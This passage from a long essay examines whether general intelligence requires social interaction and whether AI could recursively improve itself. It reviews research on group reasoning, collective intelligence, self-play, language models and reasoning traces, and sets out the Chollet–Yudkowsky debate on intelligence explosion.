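A later experiment suggests that people can criticise their own reasoning when they think it is someone else's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, asked people to solve some logic problems and give their reasons. The researchers then showed them what looked like other participants' answers and reasons, but included one of their own. About half failed to notice. More than half of those people rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier, and they did so more often when it was wrong.

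So a group helps partly by providing a reader with no stake in the argument, and one mind can be that reader if it doesn't know whose argument it is reading. An AI system could get the same benefit by checking its work without being told where the work came from, and *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* reports that some models already reason in a way that resembles a debate. Such checking would not help with errors that come from missing knowledge or a false assumption. The same mind would bring the same assumption to the second reading, so finding these errors requires a critic who knows something the author doesn't.

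### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested whether groups have a counterpart to g, the general factor in individuals' test scores. In their first study, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over scarce resources. The second study used 152 groups of two to five people. In both studies, groups that were good at one task tended to be good at the others. A single factor, which they called c, explained 43% of the variance in the first study and 44% in the second, about as much as g usually explains for individuals.

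A group's c score also predicted how well it would do on a further task. In the first study, c had a correlation of 0.52 with success at draughts against a computer. Across both studies, the average intelligence of a group's members had a correlation of only 0.15 with c, and so accounted for about 2% of the variance. Groups had higher c scores when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and lower scores when a few people did most of the talking (−0.41).

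Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this finding. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found 19 samples, only 7 of them from teams without ties to Woolley and her co-authors. Every attempt by Woolley's circle reproduced the factor, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. For example, *Not As Smart As We Think* (Barlow and Dennis, 2016) found no such factor in groups that communicated by computer, whereas *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, from Woolley's circle, found one that explained 41% of the variance in online groups.

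The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* by Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for Woolley's general factor. But Woolley co-wrote it, and Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that it included only the team's own studies and left out the published failures. In their own experiment, with 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the results better than one. They also cite work by Bates and Gupta in which members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, have since moved to a model with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning.

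The safest reading is that some groups work together better than others. It remains unclear whether one general ability explains this, or how far that ability differs from the members' own intelligence. The research compares groups with other groups, and all the participants could already talk, plan and solve puzzles before they met, so the results cannot show that an individual needs a group to be intelligent. Taking turns to speak presumably matters because each person knows things that the others don't and can share them only by talking. Copies of a program that share one memory would not have that difficulty, though they might have fewer different ideas to share.

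### From how intelligence arose to how it must arise

The case for social life as a large part of how human intelligence arose is strong. It rests more on accumulated knowledge and on children's talent for acquiring it than on brain size or the c factor. The origin claim says more than this, because it says that general intelligence can arise in no other way. Getting from one to the other takes two further premises:

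1. Human general intelligence arose through social life.
2. Social life supplied something without which general intelligence cannot arise.
3. Nothing else can supply it.
4. Therefore general intelligence can arise only through social life.

The evidence gives the second premise some support. A mind that starts with no knowledge, gets few chances to learn and is never criticised will probably not achieve much. The evidence gives the third premise almost no support, because in these studies only Trouche and colleagues tried to supply stored knowledge or criticism by other means, and they partly succeeded.

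Diamonds are a useful comparison. Natural ones form deep underground, under enormous pressure. The first factories to make diamonds reproduced that pressure with giant presses, but manufacturers later learned to grow them from gas at very low pressure. A geologist who had examined every natural diamond would have had excellent evidence of how diamonds formed, and might reasonably have guessed that they could not form without high pressure.

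Human-level intelligence has evolved only once, as far as anyone knows, and the evidence from other animals is mixed. A defender of the third premise therefore can't point to general intelligence evolving many times, always in highly social animals, which would be a reason to suspect a necessary link. The defender could instead identify something that only other minds can provide and explain why nothing else would do, as Davidson tried to do with the idea of objective truth.

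*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* describes language, writing and bureaucracy as earlier intelligence explosions, each of which joined people into larger units without improving their brains. From this pattern, it predicts that the next one will do the same. But primates had little choice. A larger brain needs more food and takes many thousands of years to evolve, so cooperation was the quicker way to get more thinking done. To extend the pattern to machines, one would have to show that enlarging or redesigning a single system also takes more time and resources than connecting many. This requires evidence about engineering costs, which the history of primates does not provide.

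The collective claim affects Good's argument more directly, because a machine cleverer than any one person might still lack the techniques that people learn from earlier generations. Burke and Wills were no less intelligent than the people who fed them, but they lacked those people's techniques. A machine with no access to what AI researchers already know would be in the same position as Burke and Wills. However well it reasoned, it would have to rediscover a great deal before it could improve on anything.

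## What AI systems show about intelligence without a society

Nobody could ethically raise a child on a desert island to see how well it learned to think, but engineers can do something similar with AI systems because they choose what a program learns from. They have built some programs that learned without any human examples and others that learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

### Learning by self-play

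In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without using any human games. DeepMind gave it the rules, and it began by playing at random. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search procedure used those estimates to look ahead. The network then learned from the search results and the outcome of each game. After millions of games against itself, AlphaZero beat a champion program in each of the three games.

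Whether playing against oneself is social depends on what one thinks other players contribute. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, compare self-play to the evolutionary arms race between cheetahs and their prey, in which each side gets faster because the other does. A beginner who played only grandmasters would never win, and so would get no sign of which moves were good. A copy of the beginner is an opponent of the right strength, and it improves at the same rate. A chess club offers similar opponents, but some of its members also know openings that the beginner has never seen and can explain them, whereas a copy knows only what the original knows. Mead and Davidson would probably not count self-play as social, because they require communication, and chess opponents need not communicate.

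Whether self-play counts as social makes little difference for a machine working alone. If it doesn't count, AlphaZero became superhuman at three games without social interaction. If it does, a program can interact socially by playing against itself, so the claim that intelligence needs social interaction doesn't rule out a solitary machine.

AlphaZero could only play board games, so it does not refute the origin claim, which is about general intelligence. It also had two advantages that are rare elsewhere. The rules let it simulate as many games as it needed with perfect accuracy, and every game ended in an indisputable result. A nurse learning to calm frightened patients, for example, has neither advantage. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues add that self-play in two-player contests eventually stops producing anything new, leaving the best players with a few strategies that beat one another in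 a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors.

### Learning from the written record

Large language models are nearly the opposite case, since they start by learning to predict text that people wrote. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) conclude that it is a mistake to think of these models as intelligent agents.

1. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and libraries, give people access to what others have learned.
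2. Social technologies, such as markets and bureaucracies, condense a mass of information into a simpler form that people can act on. Someone buying coffee needs to know its price, but not that there was a frost in Brazil.
3. Large models do both. They summarise a huge body of human writing and let people rearrange it, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language.
4. Intelligent agents do something else. They perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs about it as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals.
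5. Large models do not do these things, and making them bigger will not change that.

On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) reports Farrell's remark that the view "pushes Singularity thinking to one side". *AI as Social Technology*, which develops the argument, calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

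The first three steps are convincing. The last two are partly about the word "agent". If a model finds a security flaw and writes a program to fix it, the flaw is fixed even if we call the model a library. But Farrell and colleagues also predict that large models will be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data, and least accurate in those that are rare or entirely new. If this prevented models from discovering anything, they could not do much original AI research. Farrell and colleagues do not claim that no machine could ever do such research, and they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have the abilities in step 4.

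Even if language models owe almost everything to a society, one can still reply that inheriting a culture once is different from needing a society afterwards. A model keeps what it learned in training, as a castaway keeps her first language. The model is also better placed than Burke and Wills were at Cooper Creek, because it starts with much of what AI researchers have published.

Farrell and colleagues could answer that models still depend on people. They point out that tens of thousands of people rate models' answers during training, and that users have to know how to ask good questions. This was a fair description of practice in early 2025, but it does not show that every kind of model needs such help. A computer can test whether a program runs, for example, although people may have to judge whether a condolence letter is tactful.

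Writing also goes out of date. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues observe that an algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped give rise to quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. Neither could the physicists of the time, who had to do the experiment. The algorithm would have needed new observations, which can come from a laboratory as well as from other minds.

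### A society inside one model?

Some researchers think that a language model working alone already reasons like a group. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, studied reasoning models, which developers have trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models without this training. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four "conversational behaviours" in each chain of thought:

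- asking a question and then answering it
- shifting to a different perspective
- conflict between perspectives, as in "Wait, that can't be right"
- reconciling conflicting views.

The four models without the training showed little of this behaviour, whatever their size. After adjusting for the problem and the length of the text, Kim and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer questions than DeepSeek-V3, a model built from the same base, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. QwQ-32B exceeded its closest relative by 46 and 38 points on the same two measures. DeepSeek-R1 also showed more of these behaviours on harder problems.

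Gemini also divided each chain of thought into separate voices. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* estimates from the charts that Gemini found about 2.9 voices per chain in the reasoning models and 1.4 in the others. Kim and colleagues checked this method on transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed. When there were two speakers, Gemini assigned 82% of the text to the right one. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check does not show whether Gemini would find several voices in one person's working notes.

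To test whether conversation improves reasoning, Kim and colleagues altered a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 as it solved Countdown problems, which involve reaching a target number by arithmetic. For example, 32 can be made from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to become active for a recognisable kind of text. When they strengthened a feature associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", the model's accuracy on 1,024 problems rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they weakened it, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

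Strengthening the surprise feature doubled the model's accuracy, but most of the gain may have little to do with conversation in general. When Kim and colleagues strengthened randomly chosen conversational features, accuracy improved by only about 4 percentage points more than with randomly chosen non-conversational ones. The surprise feature also made the model check its results much more often. It may have helped mainly because a model tends to recheck its work after writing "Oh!"

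In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues examined features that seemed to track reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of them, depending on the model and data, became active when a few associated words appeared in text that contained no reasoning. Such a feature might respond to the word "wait" rather than to reconsidering. Ma and colleagues did not test Kim and colleagues' surprise feature, which Kim and colleagues described only as a marker of surprise. The finding is still a reason not to infer a debate from the words that usually accompany one. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), suppressing the most active features of another small reasoning model made it write more about its own thinking but give less information.

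Kim and colleagues also ran training experiments, which are stronger evidence. They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting but not conversation. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and it began to ask itself questions and to contradict itself more often. Before giving other copies the same training, they showed some copies examples of several characters solving problems together, and showed others a single voice solving the same problems. After 40 steps of training, the copies that had seen dialogues got about 38% right, and those that had seen monologues got about 28%.

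*A closer look at the societies of thought paper* points out that the lead faded, and the two versions of Qwen ended with almost the same accuracy. With a different small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the gap grew, and the dialogue version reached 40% while the monologue version levelled off at around 18%. The dialogue version of Qwen also learned to spot false political headlines faster than a model that had seen no examples, but that comparison cannot separate the effect of dialogue from the effect of seeing worked examples of any kind.

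These results suggest that training on dialogues can help, but the reason is unclear. In the sample dialogue that Kim and colleagues print, one character stops to recalculate, while the monologue they quote goes straight from one step to the next. The models may therefore have learned to check their work, which a single speaker can also do. A better comparison would use monologues with as many mistakes and corrections as the dialogues. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, or an independent replication of the original experiments.

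*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, which two of Kim's co-authors helped to write, makes the much bolder claims that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard problems, and that robust reasoning is a social process even within one mind. But *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* reports that in Kim and colleagues' own statistical analysis, the social behaviours account for only about 20% of the advantage. Kim and colleagues also decline to say whether the text records a discussion among simulated people or one mind's imitation of such a discussion.

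Part of this disagreement is verbal. Kim and colleagues count "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict between perspectives, but someone adding up a restaurant bill alone might think the same thing. Described without the words "social" and "conversation", the finding is that models do better when they question and correct what they have written, which both sides can accept. It is still unclear whether the model contains something like distinct reasoners or has just learned that certain phrases lead to better answers. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* considers both explanations consistent with the evidence.

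If a single model could produce a real society within itself, a solitary machine could meet the social requirement, as it could if self-play counted as social. But its inner critics would have the same gaps in knowledge as the model, since they all learned from the same training data.

### Where new knowledge comes from

A machine that has absorbed everything people know needs another source of knowledge to keep learning. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues expected finding one to become the main obstacle to progress in AI. They cite evidence that a model trained naively on its own output gradually loses the rarer kinds of material. They also note that a single agent learning by trial and error in a small, unchanging world settles into a routine and stops learning.

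Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' solution is other agents. Competition drives agents to look for resources nobody else is using, and arms races give them opponents who keep improving. Partners can pass on what they discover, and institutions can get specialists to work together. Each agent therefore faces a world the others keep changing. The researchers say each of these mechanisms has had only partial success in AI, and they propose combining them.

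Developers have since made much progress with a less social method, reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason this way, as did Kim and colleagues' small model when it learned Countdown. The correct attempts are new data that the model can produce without another agent. Because the check removes wrong answers, this differs from training a model on whatever it writes.

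*From AGI to ASI* suggests that self-generated data may overcome the shortage of human data fairly smoothly. It lists achievements of AI systems in 2026, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and nearly a thousand security flaws that AI discovered and confirmed in the Linux operating system. The list shows that AI had not run out of new things to find, but it does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because these systems had also learned from human writing.

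Mathematics may suit this method because its truths do not adapt to a learner as an opponent does, yet there is always a harder theorem to try. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues have a stronger argument about skills that involve other agents, because a program cannot check whether an ally will keep a promise in the way it can check a sum. They mention that AI reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, by combining strategic reasoning with a language model that could talk to the other players.

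### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The solution is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only rearrange what people already know.

The problem concerns transformations such as rotations. When a globe spins, most points move, but the line through the poles stays where it is, and points in the plane of the equator remain in that plane. The line and the plane are invariant subspaces. A Hilbert space is a space in which lengths and angles behave as they do in ordinary geometry, but which may have infinitely many dimensions. The question was whether every bounded linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has an invariant subspace, apart from the whole space and the single point at its centre. ("Bounded" means that it never stretches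 anything by more than a fixed factor. The subspace must also be "closed", which means that it contains all its limit points.)

The answer to the invariant subspace problem is no, because there is a transformation with no nontrivial invariant subspace. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an internal Claude research model found it, and that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the paper presenting the counterexample is only five pages long and that a formal version passed machine checking. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof from its source files, ran it through three separate checking programs, and confirmed that it answers the original question and not an easier one.

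The model inherited a great deal:

- **The question.** Mathematicians had formulated it, along with the idea of a Hilbert space, and had decided that it mattered.
- **Earlier examples.** In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read published transformations without invariant subspaces on Banach spaces, a broader class of spaces that need not have angles.
- **The means of checking.** The formal proof uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, and Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in that language. The proof relies on 55,855 definitions, theorems and other items. The new Lean files contain only 3,753 lines, so most of those items must have come from Lean and its libraries.

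The model did not get the answer from earlier written work, some of which supported the wrong conclusion. Enflo (2023), in *On the Invariant Subspace Problem in Hilbert Spaces*, claimed to prove that every such transformation has an invariant subspace, and so did a second preprint that year. Summarising what the experts had written would therefore not have settled the matter. The construction was also new, although the model may have borrowed techniques from Enflo or Read.

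This result is compatible with Farrell and colleagues' prediction that models are less accurate in unfamiliar situations, but it shows that this weakness need not prevent discovery. A model could be wrong about new problems far more often than about old ones and still make discoveries, as long as something reliably filtered out its mistakes. The result also supports the reply that inheriting a culture is different from continuing to depend on one, since the model went beyond what any person had proved.

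An earlier result shows in more detail how people and machines divide such work. The Riemann hypothesis is that certain points, the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on a single line. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that an unreleased Claude model had raised the known minimum proportion of zeros on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%. A staff member had asked the model to attempt the hypothesis itself, and it found this weaker result along the way, over two sessions. Anthropic says that the model relied on important earlier work and contributed, in part, the "courage" to treat as a whole something that one might have split into simpler parts.

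Both results bear on Collins's argument that a machine outside a research community would lack the community's tacit knowledge. Mathematicians usually acquire this knowledge, such as a sense of which approaches are worth pursuing, from teachers and colleagues. The models succeeded without such an apprenticeship. They may have picked up something equivalent to tacit knowledge from the written record and from training, or managed without it by trying more approaches than a person could.

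Collins could fairly reply that mathematics is unusually open to outsiders. A proof contains everything needed to check it, and a program can do the checking, much as the rules of chess determined whether AlphaZero had won. Odd laboratory results are harder to judge, and so are the results of small AI experiments, which may not hold up in a much larger model.

A defender of the collective claim might say that the counterexample belongs to the mathematical community, because the model could have done nothing without it. That seems fair, but Enflo could not have constructed his examples without that community either. If a person who learned most of what they know from others can still discover something none of them knew, then a machine's dependence on human culture is no reason to think it cannot improve on what it inherited.

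## The objection that intelligence depends on its surroundings

Two years before he defined intelligence as efficient learning, Chollet wrote an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He first called it *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* and later changed "Impossibility" to "Implausibility". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which MIRI published, and the computer scientist Boaz Barak responded on the blog *Windows on Theory*.

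1. Intelligence is situational. Every intelligent system suits particular problems in a particular setting, so no intelligence is truly general.
2. People's surroundings limit what they achieve, and at present limit it more than their brains do.
3. Most human intelligence lies outside brains, in books, computers, institutions and other people.
4. No single brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself. Only a civilisation can do that, and a superhuman AI would be in the same position as a single brain.
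5. Systems that improve themselves, such as science, run into bottlenecks and progress only linearly.
6. AI will therefore improve gradually, as one part of civilisation, and will not explode.

Some of these premises concern capability, meaning which problems a machine can solve, and others concern impact, meaning how much it changes the world. A brilliant engineer in prison has great capability but little impact. Good's loop requires the machine to be able to design AI, so a limit on its impact slows the loop only if the limit also prevents the machine from designing, building or testing its successor.

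### Is any intelligence general?

Chollet supports his first premise with the "No Free Lunch" theorem. Like Legg and Hutter, Yudkowsky replies that not all problems deserve equal weight. He compares ways to predict a coin that may be biased:

- One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. That is 1/2 before the first throw and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. Within a few hundred throws it does about as well as the first rule on the first rule's own coin, and it can also handle a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.
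- A person who sees heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails will soon notice the pattern and predict each throw with near certainty. Laplace's rule would only conclude that heads comes up a third of the time.

Each of these predictors is more general than the one before. If every sequence of throws were equally likely, none of them would beat chance, and even a thousand heads in a row would be no guide to the next throw. But the real world has patterns, so generality can come in degrees. Yudkowsky adds that the problem human brains solve is general enough that people, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon.

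The two men are closer on this point than the essay suggests. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *François Chollet*, Chollet granted that all intelligent systems have some generality and said that exponential growth in ability at one specific kind of task is "probably possible to some extent". Designing AI systems is one such task, so Good's loop could run even if Chollet is right that no intelligence is truly general.

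Chollet also cites feral children, who grow up outside human culture and, he says, never develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky compares this to vision. The visual cortex needs light during childhood to develop properly, but only because light was reliably present as it evolved. If one child in ten had grown up in total darkness, the eye might have evolved to send the brain simple test patterns instead. Children likewise evolved with other people around them, so they may need company because of how they evolved rather than because thinking requires it.

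Chollet is surely right that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but it doesn't follow that a machine would need a lot of it or take long to get it. As Yudkowsky points out, if an AI needed three days to learn to control an octopus's body, it would be delayed by only those three days.

### What brilliant people achieve

If brains were decisive, Chollet argues, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and would take over the world. They don't. Someone equally gifted 10,000 years ago would have had nothing to read and would have spoken a language of perhaps a few thousand words. He said in the interview that Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that he might otherwise have remained a patent clerk. (Einstein was in fact still a patent clerk when he published the special theory of relativity.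 But he had studied physics at university and knew which problems were open, which helps Chollet's case.)

Barak agrees with much of this. He thinks the people who changed history usually had more than intelligence to help them, and mentions William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and later took routine office jobs.

Yudkowsky objects to drawing conclusions about machines from differences between people. Nobody has a brain 100 times the normal size or one that runs 10,000 times as fast. Sexual reproduction also makes it very unlikely that one person will have a complex ability that others lack. If the ability needed ten genetic components, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. People are therefore a narrow sample of possible minds. The cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but it would have been wrong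 to infer that humans could not reach the Moon.

This is a good reply about capability, but the Moon example also supports the objection. Better brains made rockets possible, yet people with essentially modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone built one that could reach the Moon, because civilisation first had to develop mathematics, metallurgy and much else.

Even if discoveries have to come in a certain order, Yudkowsky can still ask why a faster mind would not get through them faster. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times as fast, and who have computers but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI would progress perhaps 50 times as fast, since the researchers would often be waiting for their programs to finish. No data support that number, but even a fivefold speedup would be a dramatic change. Chollet's claim that brains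 were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI is hard to believe.

In the interview, Chollet describes intelligence as the meeting of great problem-solving ability with a great problem. Someone who has only the ability has "potential intelligence". This is close to what others call intelligence, so part of the dispute is verbal. The rest is about whether a capable machine would have the right surroundings. For AI research it probably would, because a company that wants better AI will give its machine that problem, along with computers, data and the published literature. The company would be much less able to give it a seat in parliament or the trust of a village. The second premise is therefore a better reason to expect the machine's impact to be limited than to expect its capability at AI research to be limited.

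The third premise, that human intelligence lies mostly outside brains, fits the evidence about cumulative culture. Yudkowsky doesn't deny it, but he asks why it should slow down a machine that can use its tools directly and very quickly. An engineer has to read a program's manual and type commands to use it, whereas another program can call it in a fraction of a second.

### One mind against a civilisation

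Chollet's fourth premise bears most directly on Good's argument. He writes that it took billions of people thousands of years to reach the point of building AI, so a superhuman AI will be no more able to build its own superior than any of us are.

Yudkowsky takes this to rest on the general principle that once civilisation has put a lot of effort into a problem, no single system can get much further by itself. He considers Deep Blue enough to refute it. AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, is an even clearer counterexample, because after three days of playing against itself it had overtaken everything people had learned about Go. Kasparov also once beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters, which suggests to Yudkowsky that human brains joined only by speech do not combine very efficiently.

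The chess game is weak evidence about groups in general. In Moshman and Geil's experiment, groups did far better than individuals at a logic puzzle, so the benefit of working together evidently depends on the task. AlphaGo Zero is a better example of a system surpassing civilisation, but it did so only at Go. It did not design itself or make its own chips, and designing a better AI system, unlike Go, has no fixed rules.

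Yudkowsky's examples show that Chollet cannot rely on a general principle and needs a reason that applies to designing AI in particular. The fact that no single person has designed a greater intelligence is a weak reason, because people did not evolve to do AI research, die after a few decades and cannot copy themselves. A company could run thousands of copies of an AI system, so there is no need to compare the system with one brain. Yudkowsky thinks it makes little practical difference whether people picture such a system as one agent or a hundred, as long as it acts coherently.

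### Does science progress only linearly?

Chollet thinks nobody has to speculate about recursive self-improvement, because science already does it by producing better instruments and computers, which lead to more science. Yet he says science uses exponentially growing resources to produce a steady, linear flow of results. People who believe science is accelerating often count papers or patents, which in his view measure the resources going in. In the interview he cites work by Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the importance of major discoveries over the past century or more. The ratings showed no upward trend in physics, biology or medicine. Chollet explains this by saying that early researchers in a field make the easiest discoveries. He also thinks that improving one part of a connected system makes another part the bottleneck.

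Yudkowsky first responds that the world economy is also a self-improving system and has grown exponentially. He adds that even the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in an earlier debate on the subject, would be astonished by the idea that progress in all systems is roughly linear. But he broadly agrees with Chollet about scientific progress in recent decades. He blames bureaucracy and the need for every new scientist to learn everything from the beginning, and he would not expect either to hold back a single unified machine.

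Barak disagrees with both Chollet and Yudkowsky about science. He thinks scientific progress has been accelerating because science uses its own products. For example, physicists run computer simulations, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. He expects this to continue, mainly through better tools rather than simulated geniuses. He therefore agrees with Chollet about where improvement comes from, and with Yudkowsky that it can speed up.

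They may all be partly right, since economic output and the importance of discoveries are different measures. Even if Chollet is right about discoveries, linear progress could still be fast. Suppose each major advance in a field takes twice as much research effort as the one before. If the effort doubles every 20 years, as more people become researchers, the field will make one advance every 20 years. If AI could double the effort every year, the field would make one advance a year, and progress would still be linear. Chollet's evidence about science shows how much extra effort each advance takes, but not how fast machines could supply that effort.

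### Tools, and the minds that use them

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang makes a similar argument in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a *New Yorker* essay. In a passage quoted in *Why AI cannot make themselves smarter* (Brain Networks Laboratory, 2021), he says people have invented thousands of "cognitive tools", such as double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates. He argues that these tools help people invent more powerful ones, even though people are no more intelligent than they used to be. Chiang concludes that recursive self-improvement happens to civilisations, not individuals.

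Chiang seems right about the history, but people improved their tools and not their brains partly because they had no way to redesign their brains. Bookkeeping, for example, made merchants more effective without redesigning their brains. AI systems have no such sharp line between tool and mind. A better training method is a cognitive tool, and using it changes the next system's abilities. Chiang's conclusion also doesn't exclude an intelligence explosion, since a civilisation that includes AI systems might improve itself very fast.

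The Mac Observer quotes a second argument from Chiang in *The Singularity: Can Computers Make Themselves Smarter?* He doubts that anyone can keep optimising a system for every possible situation, and says that the idea of an explosion implies essentially no limit to such optimisation. But a process that took machines far beyond human ability and then stopped would still have been an explosion. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about limits in general when he says that a supernova is not infinitely hot but is still deadly to anyone near it.

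Jebari and Lundborg make Chiang's distinction more precise in *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018). They use "intelligence" only for an individual's cognitive capacity, and "techne" for a more general ability to solve problems, such as by using technology. A surgeon in a modern hospital and a medieval barber-surgeon may be equally intelligent, but the modern surgeon has far more techne. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has improved enormously. Techne also varies more from person to person. Jebari and Lundborg infer that if machines overtake people in techne, the transition will probably be long rather than explosive, and that human organisations could therefore control AI.

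The reasoning seems to be that a machine would overtake the people with the least techne long before those with the most. But suppose everybody's techne lies between 1 and 1,000. A machine that started at 1 and gained 10 points a year would take about a century to overtake everyone, while one whose techne doubled every year would take only ten years. The variation among people shows how much techne a machine has to gain, but not how fast it will gain it, which is what believers and sceptics disagree about.

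Techne also combines capability with access. A machine gains some techne by learning to use tools and some when people give it access to them. A developer can give an AI system a great deal of techne in an afternoon by connecting it to a data centre and a library of software. The developer could also withhold those tools, and this is a better reason for Jebari and Lundborg's hope of control than the length of the transition.

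The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, distinguishes cognitive abilities, some of which IQ tests measure, from the ability to achieve goals. A competent head without arms or legs could think of many ways to escape from a lion but could use none of them. He regards brains as tools too ("tools all the way down") and thinks the ability to achieve goals comes from a huge collection of tools. He suggests that the size of the world economy is a better indicator of a randomly chosen person's ability to achieve goals than that person's IQ. This is plausible across centuries, since an average person can now cross an ocean in a day, which no genius could do in 1500. It is less plausible when comparing two people who have the same tools.

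In *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, Vinding notes that nobody expects a country's economy to explode on reaching a certain size, and asks why intelligence should be different. He borrows the software engineer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which uses its own chips to design better ones. This makes Intel a self-improving system with superhuman abilities, yet its growth has slowed. Vinding adds that even a million times as many agents working on software would soon run into other bottlenecks, such as energy and hardware production, so asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can. He acknowledges that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but thinks recent trends are a reason for scepticism.

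Intel's engineers thought no faster with each new generation of chips, so one part of its loop hardly improved. Good's argument is about what happens when machines take over that part too. Intel is a precedent for a loop with human engineers, but only weak evidence about one without them. Vinding doubts that engineers are the main bottleneck, and if he is right, replacing them with machines would not achieve much. Unlike the limit in the lion example, a shortage of chips or electricity would restrict capability as well as impact, because a machine without them cannot train its successor.

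### Tasks that resist improvement

Sebastian Benthall tries to locate the bottlenecks by dividing intelligence into component tasks. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from a formula in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

dI/dt = O ÷ R

Here I is the system's intelligence, and dI/dt is how fast it grows. O is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. If the system works on itself, O rises with I.

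The outcome then depends on R. Suppose O equals I. If R stays at 1, intelligence grows at a rate equal to its current level, so growth is exponential. If R instead equals 1 + I, so that it rises with intelligence, the growth rate is I ÷ (1 + I), which is 0.5 when I is 1, 0.9 when I is 9 and 0.99 when I is 99. The rate approaches 1 but never reaches it, so growth becomes almost exactly linear. With recalcitrance constant at 1, the rate when I is 99 would be 99.

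To find out which case is more realistic, Benthall looks at prediction, which matters for nearly every goal. He models a predictor as an agent that starts with some initial probabilities and updates them correctly as data come in. It could improve in four ways:

- **Accuracy.** It could calculate its updates more exactly, but never more than perfectly.
- **Speed.** It could find faster algorithms, up to the limit of its hardware.
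- **Initial probabilities.** Better ones would help, but without data the agent has no way to tell which are better.
- **Data.** More informative data would help, and Benthall sees no upper bound here. But the agent has to get them from the world, at a cost that depends on its surroundings.

He concludes that a system cannot improve much by rewriting its own software, and that policymakers should worry more about access to data and hardware. He admits that his argument isn't decisive.

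The limits are real, but Benthall does not estimate how far existing systems are from them. Perfect updating over a rich set of hypotheses would take an impossible amount of computing, as AIXI shows, so accuracy and speed may still have a great deal of room to improve. Some discoveries also need no new data about the world. The model that solved the invariant subspace problem did so by reasoning, and an ideal predictor of Benthall's kind would have had the answer from the start. His argument is strongest for machines that have to learn facts nobody can work out by reasoning alone, such as the side effects of a drug.

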